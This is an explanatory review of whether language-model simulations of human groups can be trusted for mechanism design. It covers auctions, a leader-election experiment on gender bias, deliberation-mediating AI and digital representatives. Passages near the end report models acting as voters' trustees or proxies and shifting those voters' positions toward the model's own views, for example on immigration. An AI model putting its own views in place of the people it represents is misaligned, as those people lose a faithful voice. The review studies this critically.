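# Should AI simulations of human groups be trusted for mechanism design, and which human biases must they preserve?

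## What mechanism design asks of a simulated group

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design mechanisms, the rules that turn people's choices into a group outcome. An auction turns bids into a winner and a price, an election turns ballots into an officeholder, and a matching scheme turns ranked lists into places at schools or hospitals. The designer starts with a goal and looks for rules that will achieve it. This is difficult because participants know things the designer does not, such as what an object is worth to them, and may use that knowledge for their own ends. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson won the 2007 economics prize for laying the foundations of the theory. In *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited the theory with helping economists identify efficient trading mechanisms, regulation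 schemes and voting procedures.

Some researchers now test such rules on simulated groups before, or instead of, testing them on people. In a simulated group, a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) runs several agents, each playing one participant under the same mechanism. Researchers disagree about how much a designer can learn about people from such a test.

### Objectives

Whether a mechanism works well depends on the designer's objective. A seller may want revenue, while a government may care more about efficiency, which in an auction means that the object goes to whoever values it most. Other designers want fairness, such as equal chances for people with equal claims, and a committee writing the rules for choosing its own chair presumably wants an able one. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), distinguishes private sellers,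 who usually want the highest price, from public sellers, who have broader aims. These objectives can conflict. A minimum bid may raise a seller's average revenue, but it leaves the object unsold whenever nobody meets it, even if some bidder values the object more than the seller does.

Early theorists could say a lot about objectives without asking how well people understood the rules. Hurwicz imagined each participant at a console with dials to set, as a simplified picture of ordinary buying and selling. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li 2024) explains that this changed in the 1990s, when economists began to write the rules for selling radio frequencies and for matching American medical graduates to hospitals. Participants now had to read those rules and act on them, and some acted against their own interest. The medical match gives applicants practically no reason to misstate their preferences,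 and its organisers tell them so, yet 17 percent of applicants in one survey said they had done so anyway. Some university applicants in Hungary ranked a course without a scholarship above the same course with one. A designer therefore needs to predict both what participants would do if they played well and what they will actually do.

### Equilibrium and three auctions

Theorists usually make the first prediction by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no participant could do better by changing only their own. In an auction, where bidders do not know one another's values, a strategy is a rule for what to bid at each value the bidder might have. Equilibrium is a demanding standard. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), describes it as mainly a theory of players who have had the chance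 to learn from experience or to coordinate their expectations in some other way.

In some mechanisms, participants don't need to guess what others will do. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting what they want, whatever the others do. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values an object at $40 and considers bidding $35, $40, or $50. The table shows the bidder's gain, which is $40 minus the price if they win and zero if they lose.

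| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $35 | Gain from bidding $40 | Gain from bidding $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $38 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $45 | $0 | $0 | −$5 |
| $55 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $40 column is never worse than the other two, and it beats each of them in at least one row. This is because a bid determines only whether the bidder wins, while someone else's bid sets the price. A bidder who bids $35 misses a profitable win when the best rival bid is between $35 and $40, and one who bids $50 adds only wins at prices between $40 and $50, which lose money. The same reasoning holds for any value and any other bid, so truthful bidding is the best strategy even for someone who knows nothing about the rivals.

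People in laboratories still often bid above their value. In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) found that most bids in their second-price auctions were above the bidder's value. Experimenters can be sure of this because they set the values. They tell each subject what the imaginary object is worth to that subject, and they pay the winner that amount in cash, minus the price.

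In a first-price auction the highest bidder pays their own bid, so bidders have to shade their bids below their value by an amount that depends on what their rivals are likely to do. With five bidders who care only about their average gain, and whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, the equilibrium is for each to bid four-fifths of their value, or $32 on a value of $40. In an ascending clock auction the price rises in steps, bidders choose at each step whether to stay or leave for good, and the last one left pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. The best plan is to stay until the price reaches one's value, which is equivalent to bidding one's value in a second-price auction, but laboratory bidders soon follow this plan in the clock auction. Li's explanation is that they don't have to work through a table of cases. They only need to see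 that staying can't lead to a loss while the price is below their value, provided they mean to leave in time, and can't lead to a gain once the price is above it.

These differences in behaviour matter because theory alone sometimes gives a designer no reason to prefer one mechanism over another. William Vickrey proved in 1961 that first-price and second-price auctions bring the seller the same revenue on average, provided that bidders care only about their average gain and draw their values independently from the same range. Laboratory tests have contradicted that prediction, so a seller who wants more revenue has to know how real bidders depart from equilibrium. Experiments with paid subjects can show this, but they are slow and expensive, and simulated groups might offer an alternative.

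### How a simulated group is built

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for simulating auctions with three bidders. A computer program draws a value for each bidder, in the basic case a number between 0 and 49. It then writes each bidder a separate prompt (the text a language model receives and responds to) containing the auction's rules, that bidder's value and an instruction to maximize expected profit. The model replies with a short plan and a bid placed between fixed markers. The program extracts the three bids, compares them, and calculates the winner, the price and each bidder's profit. In a clock auction, it prompts each bidder at every price step to stay or leave. The program draws new values for each auction, and the bidders get no record of earlier ones.

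All three bidders in such an auction are the same model. They differ only in the values they receive and in a little randomness in the model's output, which the researcher can adjust. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 simulated bidders for less than $400.

Their bidders had no names, ages or personalities. Many other researchers add a persona, a description of the person the model should play. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. Researchers can list background characteristics such as age, gender and education, or build a "digital twin" of one real person by supplying an archive of that person's survey answers and interview transcripts. Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, needed personas because they simulated an election in which voters could see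 one another's names and gender. They gave each agent the profile and survey answers of one human participant, then led it through the task in stages, copying its earlier answers into each new prompt.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) warns that language models tend to act as an "average persona", so agents with quite different descriptions may still make much the same choices. That could matter a great deal in an auction, where the price depends on the highest bids rather than the typical one.

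The type of model also matters. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues a passage as its likely writer would, imitating a careless bidder as readily as a careful one. Developers then usually train it further, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, to behave as a helpful assistant. The result is called an aligned model. Public chatbots are aligned models, as are the commercial models in the auction and election simulations just described. The extra training may make a simulation less like human behaviour, because the people who rate an assistant's answers presumably reward sound reasoning and courtesy more than lifelike error. Qian and colleagues note that such training can reduce biased output, but often makes the model somewhat less faithful to what people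 do.

### What counts as a human bias

Researchers use "bias" to mean almost any systematic difference between human choices and a stated standard, such as equilibrium play or electing the ablest candidate. The word covers at least three different things.

Some departures are mistakes, in which people fail at what they themselves are trying to do. One example is bidding above value in a second-price auction, for which Kagel and Levin ruled out other explanations. Risk preferences cannot explain it, since bidding one's value is best regardless of them. Spite towards likely winners would show up mainly among bidders with low values, but the overbidding did not depend on the value drawn. If people simply enjoyed winning, they should also overbid in ascending auctions, but there they soon stop. The remaining explanation is misjudgement, which is understandable because a higher bid does improve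 the chance of winning and in most auctions costs nothing extra, as the $30 and $38 rows of the table illustrate.

Other departures come from preferences that the standard leaves out. Someone who refuses $1 out of $10 because the split seems unfair, leaving both sides with nothing, cares about fairness as well as money. The refusal looks like an error only if the standard counts money alone. Similarly, a bidder in a first-price auction who dislikes risk will bid more than the equilibrium bid for people who care only about their average gain. They reasonably accept a smaller gain if they win in exchange for a better chance of winning.

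The third kind of bias is prejudice about other people, as when voters pass over the ablest candidate because she is a woman. Prejudice is judged against what would be a good outcome for the group, and much of the harm falls on the person rejected. It can overlap with the other two kinds. Voters who wrongly believe that men will do the job better are making a mistake that evidence about the candidates might correct. The same evidence may not change the votes of people who simply prefer to be led by men, because they are acting on a preference.

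A designer would respond differently to mistakes, preferences and prejudices. Clearer rules can prevent a mistake, while a taste for fairness may belong in the design objective. Prejudice may call for rules that hide candidates' names. To test whether hiding names would help, the designer needs simulated voters who discriminate when names are visible. With unprejudiced simulated voters, the trial would show no benefit even if hiding names made a large difference among real voters. Reproducing a prejudice in a simulation describes it without implying approval, as a crime survey describes crime. However, Qian and colleagues caution that agents built from identity cues such as gender or ethnicity can reinforce stereotypes by presenting them as representative behaviour.

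### Two questions and four views

Should a designer who is choosing rules for people trust results from a simulated group? If the group has to resemble people to be useful, which of their mistakes, preferences and prejudices must it preserve?

The literature offers roughly four views. Qian and colleagues hold that a faithful simulation, judged by how closely it reproduces what people do, has to keep human biases, including prejudice. For other purposes, such as mediating within a group, they see value in an idealised simulation, which is judged by how good its outcome is and should choose better than people do. Shah and colleagues argue that simulated bidders can show which of two auctions people will find harder to play well, even when the bidders' errors differ from human errors in size and direction. Hullman and colleagues are the most cautious, holding that simulated results cannot by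 themselves confirm a claim about people, because matching human behaviour well in past studies does not rule out systematic error in the next one.

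## The view that a faithful simulation must keep human biases

Qian and colleagues write that "faithful simulation of human groups requires accepting human biases," and that anyone who wants better outcomes has to accept that the simulated group will diverge from real ones. They call a model a mirror if it reproduces human choices, including prejudiced ones, and a mask if it covers up the prejudice and reaches better outcomes. They recommend mirrors for mechanism design.

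The argument for keeping human biases in a simulation applies to more than prejudice. Suppose a committee keeps passing over its ablest members when it elects a chair, and a designer is considering whether to hide candidates' names, require every member to stand, or set a test. Which rule helps most depends on whether the able members don't stand or stand and lose. If the able members in a simulation stood and won, the simulated committee would elect a good chair under all three rules, and the designer couldn't tell which rule would help the real one.

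This shows that a simulation without the relevant bias will fail, but including the bias isn't enough, because it also has to respond to a new rule as it does in people. Qian and colleagues ran both human and simulated groups with names visible and with names hidden, so their experiment can also be used to check that response.

### The Lost at Sea election

Psychologists have used the Lost at Sea exercise since the 1970s. Group members imagine they are stranded on a raft and judge which salvaged items matter most for survival. Experimenters can score the answers against a ranking by experts. In earlier face-to-face studies, groups elected men as leaders more often than women, although men were no better at the task.

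Qian and colleagues moved the exercise online. They recruited 824 people, most in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, and dropped any group that lost a member. That left 748 people in 187 groups of four. Each group had two men and two people the study calls "non-male", meaning they had not chosen "he/him" pronouns; nearly all of these were women. In 88 groups, members chose a name, a picture and pronouns that the others could see. In the other 99, the software gave each member a gender-neutral animal name such as "Bear" or "Cat".

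Everyone first chose the more useful item in each of five pairs, such as nylon rope or mosquito netting. The group discussed its choices in a text chat, and each member then rated their own willingness to lead from 0 to 10. The two most willing became candidates. Each member ranked the others, and the candidate who did better in the rankings became leader. The leader then judged five new pairs, and each correct answer raised everyone's pay. All four members also judged the new pairs privately, so the experimenters could later work out who would have been the best leader.

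For each participant, the researchers then created three simulated counterparts, each with a different model: Claude Haiku 3.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google (Claude, GPT and Gemini from here on). Each persona covered age, sex, ethnicity, employment, and survey answers about survival experience, leadership experience, appetite for risk, and whether men or women make better leaders. The agents read the transcript of the human group's chat instead of holding their own discussion, then rated their willingness, voted and judged the new pairs. The researchers also reran the 99 pseudonymous groups without personas.

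### The optimal leader gap

Qian and colleagues measure how well a group chose its leader by the optimal leader gap, which is the best member's score minus the elected leader's score. They count the whole gap as self-exclusion if the best member was not one of the two candidates, and as peer-exclusion if the best member stood and lost.

Consider an invented group:

| Member | Correct answers out of 5 | Willingness to lead |
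|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 |
| Cara | 4 | 7 |
| Dev | 2 | 5 |

Ben and Cara are the most willing, so they become the candidates. Suppose the group elects Ben. The gap is 5 − 3 = 2 correct answers, or 40 percent of the five available. All of it is self-exclusion, because Ana was not a candidate. If Ana had rated her willingness at 9, she would have stood against Ben. If the group had still elected Ben, the same gap would all be peer-exclusion.

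The formula attributes the whole loss to either self-exclusion or bad voting, so the self-exclusion figure can include some loss caused by bad voting. In the first version of the story, the formula attributes both lost answers to Ana's reluctance, even though the voters also passed over Cara, who would have halved the gap.

### What the people did

When names were visible, people elected a man in 57 of 88 groups, or 64.8 percent. The average gap was 14.5 percent, or about 0.7 of a correct answer. Self-exclusion accounted for 5.0 points of the gap and peer-exclusion for 9.5. Men and non-men did about equally well on the task, so ability doesn't explain why men won so often.

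Men rated their willingness to lead at 6.7 on average, compared with 5.5 for non-men. But 76 of the 88 groups had both men and non-men as candidates, so most of men's advantage must have come from the vote.

*The gender bias that won't die* (Bhatia, 2026), an interview with Crystal Qian published by the company that recruited the participants, reports that some participants changed their vote because they expected the member they privately thought more competent to lose. They had no financial reason to do this, since they earned more from an able leader and nothing for backing a winner. If this was common, part of what looks like prejudice was a guess about other people's prejudice, and a faithful simulation would have to reproduce those guesses too.

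### Mirrors, masks and a poor fit

The next table shows how often each simulated group elected the same member as the human group it copied. Picking one of the four members at random would match the human group's choice 25 percent of the time.

| Model | Names visible | Names hidden | Names hidden, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.5% | 39.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 46.6% | 35.4% | 29.3% |
| Claude | 28.4% | 37.4% | 22.2% |

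Gemini is the best example of a mirror. With names visible, it agreed with people in about 46 percent of groups, and its gap was 10.7 percent, made up of 4.3 points of self-exclusion and 6.4 of peer-exclusion. Those figures are all lower than the human ones, but chance could explain the differences. Claude is Qian and colleagues' example of a mask. It agreed with people little more often than a random pick would, and its gap was 2.0 percent.

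The 25 percent baseline is a little too low. Since people elected men in 64.8 percent of the identified groups, a program that always picked one of the two men at random would have agreed with them 32 percent of the time. Gemini and GPT still beat that comfortably, but they chose a different leader than the human group did more than half the time.

GPT, which Qian and colleagues also call a mirror, doesn't fit the label well. It had the highest agreement with people, but it elected men in 44 of the 88 identified groups, so it showed no bias towards men. Claude, which they call a mask, elected men in 50. GPT's gap, at 8.0 percent, was also clearly smaller than the human one. A model can often agree with people about individual leaders and still fail to reproduce the bias that a designer is studying.

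The researchers also tested an open model, Gemma 3, which neither reproduced the human biases nor masked them. Its agents did better on the survival task when they played men, averaging 4.2 correct answers against 3.7 when they played non-men. The human participants showed no such difference, so the simulation had introduced a new bias. A designer who used it might conclude that electing men was good judgement.

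Agreement fell when the researchers removed the personas. Claude and GPT came close to the random baseline, and Gemini's 33 percent was no longer significantly above it. Qian and colleagues conclude that a simulation needs identity cues to reproduce human elections. The cleanest evidence is in the last two columns of the table, which cover the same 99 groups. Agreement there fell by about six points for Gemini and GPT and by 15 for Claude. However, removing the personas took away survey answers, such as a participant's account of running a sales team, as well as age and sex, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the persona mattered.

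### What happened when the names were hidden

A designer deciding whether to hide names mainly needs to know what effect that would have, and the effect isn't obvious. Qian and colleagues cite research in which removing personal details from job applications reduced the hiring of minority candidates, because it also removed context that had helped them.

In this experiment, people and models moved in different directions:

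| Group | Men elected, names visible | Men elected, names hidden | Gap, names visible | Gap, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65% | 55% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Gemini | 61% | 58% | 10.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT | 50% | 59% | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude | 57% | 73% | 2.0% | 4.2% |

Hiding names lowered the share of men among human leaders by ten points and reduced the gap. Peer-exclusion fell from 9.5 to 4.2 points, while self-exclusion rose slightly, from 5.0 to 6.5. This is roughly what one would expect if voters discriminated, because a pseudonym hides a candidate's gender from voters but not from the candidate.

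A designer who had only Gemini's results would have expected hiding names to help slightly, while one who had only GPT's or Claude's would have expected it to do harm, with more men elected and a larger gap. This would have been hard to predict from the models' results with names visible. Claude's 57 percent was closer to the human 65 percent than GPT's 50 percent was, but Claude's result moved furthest in the wrong direction when names were hidden.

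The human result is itself uncertain. Qian and colleagues report that the share of men was significantly above half with names visible but not with names hidden, which does not test whether the share changed. Comparing the two shares directly (57 of 88 and 54 of 99) gives a z-score of about 1.4, so a difference this large would turn up about 15 percent of the time even if hiding names had no effect. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. Reliably detecting a true ten-point fall would take around 360 groups in each condition, or nearly 2,900 people.

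This uncertainty affects the models differently. Gemini's three-point fall is consistent with the human result, but it is also consistent with no effect, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemini got the effect right. Claude's case is clearer. The difference between its 16-point rise and the human ten-point fall gives a z-score of about 2.6, which chance alone would produce about once in a hundred times. GPT lies in between, at about 1.8. (These calculations treat the human and simulated groups as independent, which is only approximately true because the agents read the human transcripts.)

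The models seem to have gone wrong in their willingness ratings. When names were hidden, the difference between men and non-men shrank from 1.2 points to 0.8 among people, but it grew in all three models: from 0.7 to 1.2 in Gemini, from 0.4 to 0.6 in GPT, and from 0.8 to 1.3 in Claude. None of these changes is large enough to be convincing alone, but all three models moved in the opposite direction from people. A pseudonymous agent's private persona still included its sex, so it could play a man or a woman even though nobody else in the group could see which. The result is plainest in Claude's groups. With names hidden, 27 of them had two candidates of the same gender category, and in 25 of those both were men.

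Simulated groups could fail in this way even if they matched people perfectly before the rule changed. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bias Cascade* with a small example. Two players each choose 0 or 1 at random in the first round, and succeed if they choose the same number in the second. The first player always repeats their first-round choice. If the second player can't see that choice, they repeat their own, so human and simulated pairs both succeed half the time. If the designer reveals it, the human second player copies it and the pair always succeeds, while the simulated second player does the opposite and the pair always fails. Each player still chooses 0 and 1 equally often, so a researcher who compared only individual choices would miss the difference.

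Zheng and colleagues also tested language models on 30 tasks based on classic human studies. They asked each model which way an intervention would push people, then had it play the participants with and without the intervention. On their measure of directional accuracy, the best model scored 0.847 when asked and 0.453 when its simulated participants had to produce the effect. A model may describe a human bias well and still fail to act it out when the conditions change.

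Qian and colleagues' principle still holds as a minimum requirement, but a designer also needs simulated voters who discriminate because they can see the names, and who discriminate less or not at all when the names are hidden. Matching the human result under the existing rule is weak evidence that a simulated group has this property. A better test is whether the group reproduces the effect of a rule change that researchers have already tried on enough human groups to measure that effect well.

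### Does Claude correct for bias?

Qian and colleagues suggest that Claude used visible names and pronouns to compensate for bias, and reverted to male-coded patterns without them. This is plausible because alignment training can make a model less faithful to people. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier studies of opinions and individual judgements in support of this concern. But Gemini and GPT are aligned too, so alignment training alone can't explain why Claude behaved differently.

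The main evidence for correction is Claude's 2 percent gap, and there is a simpler explanation for much of it. If all four members of a group have the same score, the gap is zero whoever wins. Claude's agents came close to that, as these figures for the groups with visible names show:

| Group | Average score out of 5 | Spread of scores | Men and non-men tied for best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
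| Humans | 3.18 | 0.94 | 36% | 14.5% |
| Gemini | 3.25 | 0.82 | 51% | 10.7% |
| GPT | 3.28 | 0.61 | 66% | 8.0% |
| Claude | 2.84 | 0.40 | 93% | 2.0% |

The spread here is the average of the spreads reported for men and non-men. Qian and colleagues label these standard errors, but they must be standard deviations, which measure how far individual scores typically lie from the average. A standard error of 0.4 in samples of this size would require scores to vary far more than a 0-to-5 scale allows.

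In this table the gap shrinks as the scores become more alike. In 82 of Claude's 88 groups, at least one man and one non-man shared the top score, so voters could have favoured men when choosing between them without any loss. Such uniformity is common. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much behaviour varied. Most of those that did found less variation than among people.

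A rough calculation suggests that Claude's elections left a small gap between leader and best member largely because its agents scored so alike. Claude's average and spread are close to what would result if 84 percent of its agents answered three pairs correctly and the rest answered two. On that assumption, men and non-men would tie for best in about 95 percent of groups, near the actual 93 percent. A leader chosen at random would fall short of the best member by 0.16 of an answer on average, a gap of about 3 percent. Claude's elections left a gap of 2 percent, so its voters may have done slightly better than a lottery. Among people, elections left a gap of 14.5 percent, and a lottery would have left about 18 percent if scores followed a roughly bell-shaped curve.

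The same point weakens the claim that Claude's choices got worse because the names disappeared. Its gap doubled to 4.2 percent when names were hidden and rose to 6.1 percent when the personas were also removed. But the spread of its agents' scores also rose, from 0.40 to 0.48 and then 0.63. More varied scores let voters make larger errors, whether or not they had been correcting for anything.

Another problem with treating a small gap as a sign of merit is that the gap for a Claude group uses the agents' scores, not those of the people they represent. When Claude's voters read a transcript and chose "Jon", the researchers compared the score of the agent playing Jon with the scores of the other three agents. The result does not show whether Jon himself was the most able person in his group. Testing that would require the human scores of the members Claude elected. Claude's leaders also weren't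 especially good at the task. Its agents had the lowest average score in the table, and a human leader chosen at random would have scored about 3.2, probably more than a typical leader in a Claude group.

Men won 57 percent of Claude's elections with names visible and 73 percent with names hidden, a change that near-identical scores can't explain. The change has a z-score of about 2.3, which is significant at the usual 5 percent level but not at the stricter 1 percent level that Qian and colleagues set for themselves. It still suggests that Claude behaved differently when gender was visible, and it fits their idea of correction. It would also fit a simpler account, in which Claude's agents played their assigned sex more strongly when gender appeared only in the private persona. Choosing between the two would take a new experiment, perhaps one that varied the visible pronouns while keeping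 the persona and the transcript fixed.

### The conditions behind the agreement

The simulations relied heavily on human data that a designer considering an untried rule would not normally have. The agents read real conversations, which for the hidden-name test came from people already using pseudonyms. Their personas also included survey answers that participants gave after the task. GPT and Claude moved in the wrong direction even though they had been given part of the human outcome.

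Qian and colleagues had good reason to use human transcripts, because the discussions that early versions of the agents wrote themselves developed in ways that human ones did not. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, show how different such discussions can be. They had teams of four agents discuss a version of Lost at Sea, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mixture. In one condition, they gave a single agent the experts' reasoning about every item and told the others who the expert was. Human teams in earlier studies usually matched their best member once they knew who it was. The simulated teams did clearly worse than their expert, because they tended to compromise between informed and uninformed views. A simulated committee that talks before it votes might therefore fail to use its members' expertise in a way that human committees don't, and a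 designer could write rules to fix a problem that real committees don't have.

Qian and colleagues used one prompt template, which they had revised about ten times while testing it on part of the same sample. Agreement dropped if the prompt didn't insist strongly enough that the agent stay in character. Some of the reported agreement may therefore come from tuning the prompt to these participants, and a different prompt could have changed how the agents mirrored or masked human biases. The stakes were also low, since a poor leader cost each member a small bonus. Prejudice may work differently when people choose someone they will have to work under.

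The models were the small versions that each company offered in April 2025, and all three companies have since released much more capable ones. Qian and colleagues expected larger models to match human choices more often, and called their figures a likely lower bound. But a higher match rate under one rule would not be enough to reassure a designer. GPT matched human choices more often than any other model when names were visible, yet its results still went in the wrong direction when names were hidden.

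## The view that simulated groups should choose better than people do

Whether a simulation should keep human biases depends on what it is for. A designer testing a rule wants to predict what people will do under it. Someone who asks a simulated group for advice wants a good decision, and copied biases would interfere with that. If a committee that keeps passing over its ablest members asked a faithful simulation of itself to recommend a chair, the simulation would recommend the person the committee was going to elect anyway. Qian and colleagues accept this, and recommend masks for mediation, where correcting a group's behaviour may be the whole purpose.

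The argument is easiest to accept for mistakes. People who bid above their value in second-price auctions lose money by it, and would presumably prefer a representative that didn't. The argument is also fairly easy to accept in the case of prejudice, at least for the people prejudice harms. It is harder to accept for preferences. If a representative accepts $1 out of $10 on behalf of someone who would have refused it as unfair, it is applying a standard that the person rejects rather than correcting an error.

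Political theorists have long argued over a similar choice, whether representatives should be delegates, who vote as their constituents would, or trustees, who vote for what they judge best for their constituents. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his effort. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, point out that researchers mostly evaluate simulated voters as delegates, by how well they match people's stated views. They argue that the same models are also worth evaluating as trustees, since language models know more than most voters about many subjects.

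### The Habermas Machine

Two Google DeepMind systems show how language models can help a group reach a decision. Both include simulated people, but neither depends on those people choosing better than real ones.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the better-known system, the Habermas Machine, which was built to help small groups agree on political questions. About five people each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts statements that might represent the whole group's views. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts. The machine counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the most successful drafts. The members then rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner,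 and the machine repeats the process with the criticisms added.

The second model simulates the group's members, and it has to do so faithfully. If it left out a member's prejudices, the election might choose a statement that the real member disliked. The machine is designed to find common ground, which a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), describes as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. The predictions also need to be equally accurate for everyone. According to the essay, a model that misreads people who write in non-standard English would put them in the position of voters with a confusing ballot.

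Tessler and colleagues judged the machine mainly by its users' approval. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote statements to compete with the machine's, earning a bonus each time the group preferred the mediator's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so this doesn't show how the machine would compare with professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions did not differ significantly, although the paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

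Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. It rose by about eight points after mediation, but didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. They found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than whether the mediator is a machine. Minorities made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and their views received 29 percent of the weight in the first statement and 36 percent after the criticisms.

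However, seeking approval cannot correct a prejudice the whole group shares. If every member of a committee thinks women make poor leaders, they could all approve a statement to that effect. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed or harmful opinions may produce ill-informed or harmful statements. The machine can find a compromise the members hadn't noticed, but it has no independent standard for a good decision.

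### Digital representatives

A digital representative takes an absent person's place in this kind of procedure. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative by its effect on the outcome. They compare how much each member would gain from the group's decision with the real person taking part and with the representative instead, then take the largest difference across all the mechanisms under consideration. The smaller that difference, the better the representative. By this definition, a representative can use quite different words from the person it stands for but must include any objection that would have changed the result.

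Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on 1,662 recorded sessions, in which people had written opinions, criticised a draft statement and received a revised one. They trained two language models, one about 30 times the size of the other, to use a person's opinion and the draft to write the criticism that person would have given. They held back 330 sessions, with new people and new questions, for testing.

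One participant in those sessions supported a compulsory wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive the rich abroad. The larger trained model's response agreed with the draft and included the same worry. The smaller model's response contained only agreement and praise for how the draft captured the nuances of the issue, and a group of representatives that responded this way would approve almost anything.

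The researchers then replaced the human criticisms with simulated ones and compared the resulting revised statements with those based on the human criticisms. With trained representatives, members' estimated approval fell little or not at all, even when every criticism was simulated. For models without this training, it fell significantly. Replacing only one person's criticism was a weak test because the mediating model tended to ignore unusual criticisms.

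Jarrett and colleagues therefore judged their representatives by how closely they resembled the people they copied. They estimated approval of the new statements with another model instead of asking people to rate them, a gap they acknowledge. They also stress that the representatives carry over people's biases and are intended for simulation, not to replace people in real decisions. In the terms used here, a digital representative is a faithful simulation, although the name suggests someone who might exercise judgment.

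### Where the standard comes from

A simulated group can be said to choose better than people do only by some standard of what is better. In Lost at Sea, that standard is the experts' ranking of the items. How many immigrants a country should admit and how a city should divide its budget have no established correct answer, so someone has to choose a standard, and that choice can determine the outcome.

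Even a system that aims only at approval has to decide whose approval counts for how much. Suppose five people rate two statements from 0 to 10:

| Statement | Each of four members | Fifth member | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 29 | 5 |

A utilitarian rule, which adds up the ratings, chooses A. A rule inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which considers only the least satisfied member, chooses B. A ranked vote also chooses A, because four of the five members prefer it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried both utilitarian and Rawlsian rules, and that a designer could also give minorities extra weight.

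Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas never held that discussion should be steered towards consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the training data, the target and the voting rule each reflect a view of what discussion should achieve. But these choices are visible, so people can dispute them.

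The standard is harder to see when a user asks a model what would be best for someone. Fulay and colleagues tested this with 100 fictional American voters and four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As a delegate, each model predicted how a voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it scored how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", and the researchers cast whichever vote scored higher.

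In one version, the model gave separate scores for the short and the long term. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the short term and 80 in the long term, while "no" scores 60 and 50. A trustee that considers only the short term votes no, and one that considers only the long term votes yes. The researchers openly set how much weight each term received, but the model produced the scores.

They also asked each model for its own position, without a voter to represent. On contested issues, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards that position. GPT-4o's votes agreed with its own position 63 percent of the time as a delegate and 83 percent as a trustee. Across the four models, average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The change was largest for Republican voters, whose votes matched the models' positions 19 percent of the time under delegates and 62 percent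 under trustees. For Democrats, the figure fell from 92 to 86 percent.

Fulay and colleagues see a benefit on issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, because trustees generally moved towards the expert view. But every model's own position on those issues already matched the experts' view, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were following the evidence or just moving towards their own positions, as they did on immigration. The voters were also fictional, so the researchers couldn't ask them whether they felt well served.

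The same drift may occur when nobody has asked for a trustee. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that combines the two DeepMind ideas. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then writes opinions and ranks proposed statements in online debates on the user's behalf. The opinions within a debate had an average similarity of 0.745 (1 would mean identical in meaning) when agents worked from their notes alone, compared with 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same four words.

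Low and colleagues think the output may have reflected the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. But the comparison rests on only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who agree to an interview on a topic may have more distinctive views about it.

### Idealised without anyone asking

In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of drift in conversation. They put agents in simulated chatrooms, gave each one a social role such as teacher or engineer, and had them take turns discussing a topic. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek and compared the chats with two large collections of human conversations. They told the agents to stay in role and respond to the conversation, and nothing in the design required ideal behavior.

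| Measure | How the researchers computed it | What they found in the simulated chats |
|---|---|---|
| Social roles | Sorted the roles that models invented into standard occupations | 27 to 62 percent were professionals, against 10 percent of the world's workforce |
| Similarity | Compared the meaning of successive messages | Messages repeated one another more than in human chats |
| Keyword persistence | Tracked how important a word remained after its first appearance | Early topics dominated the rest of the chat |
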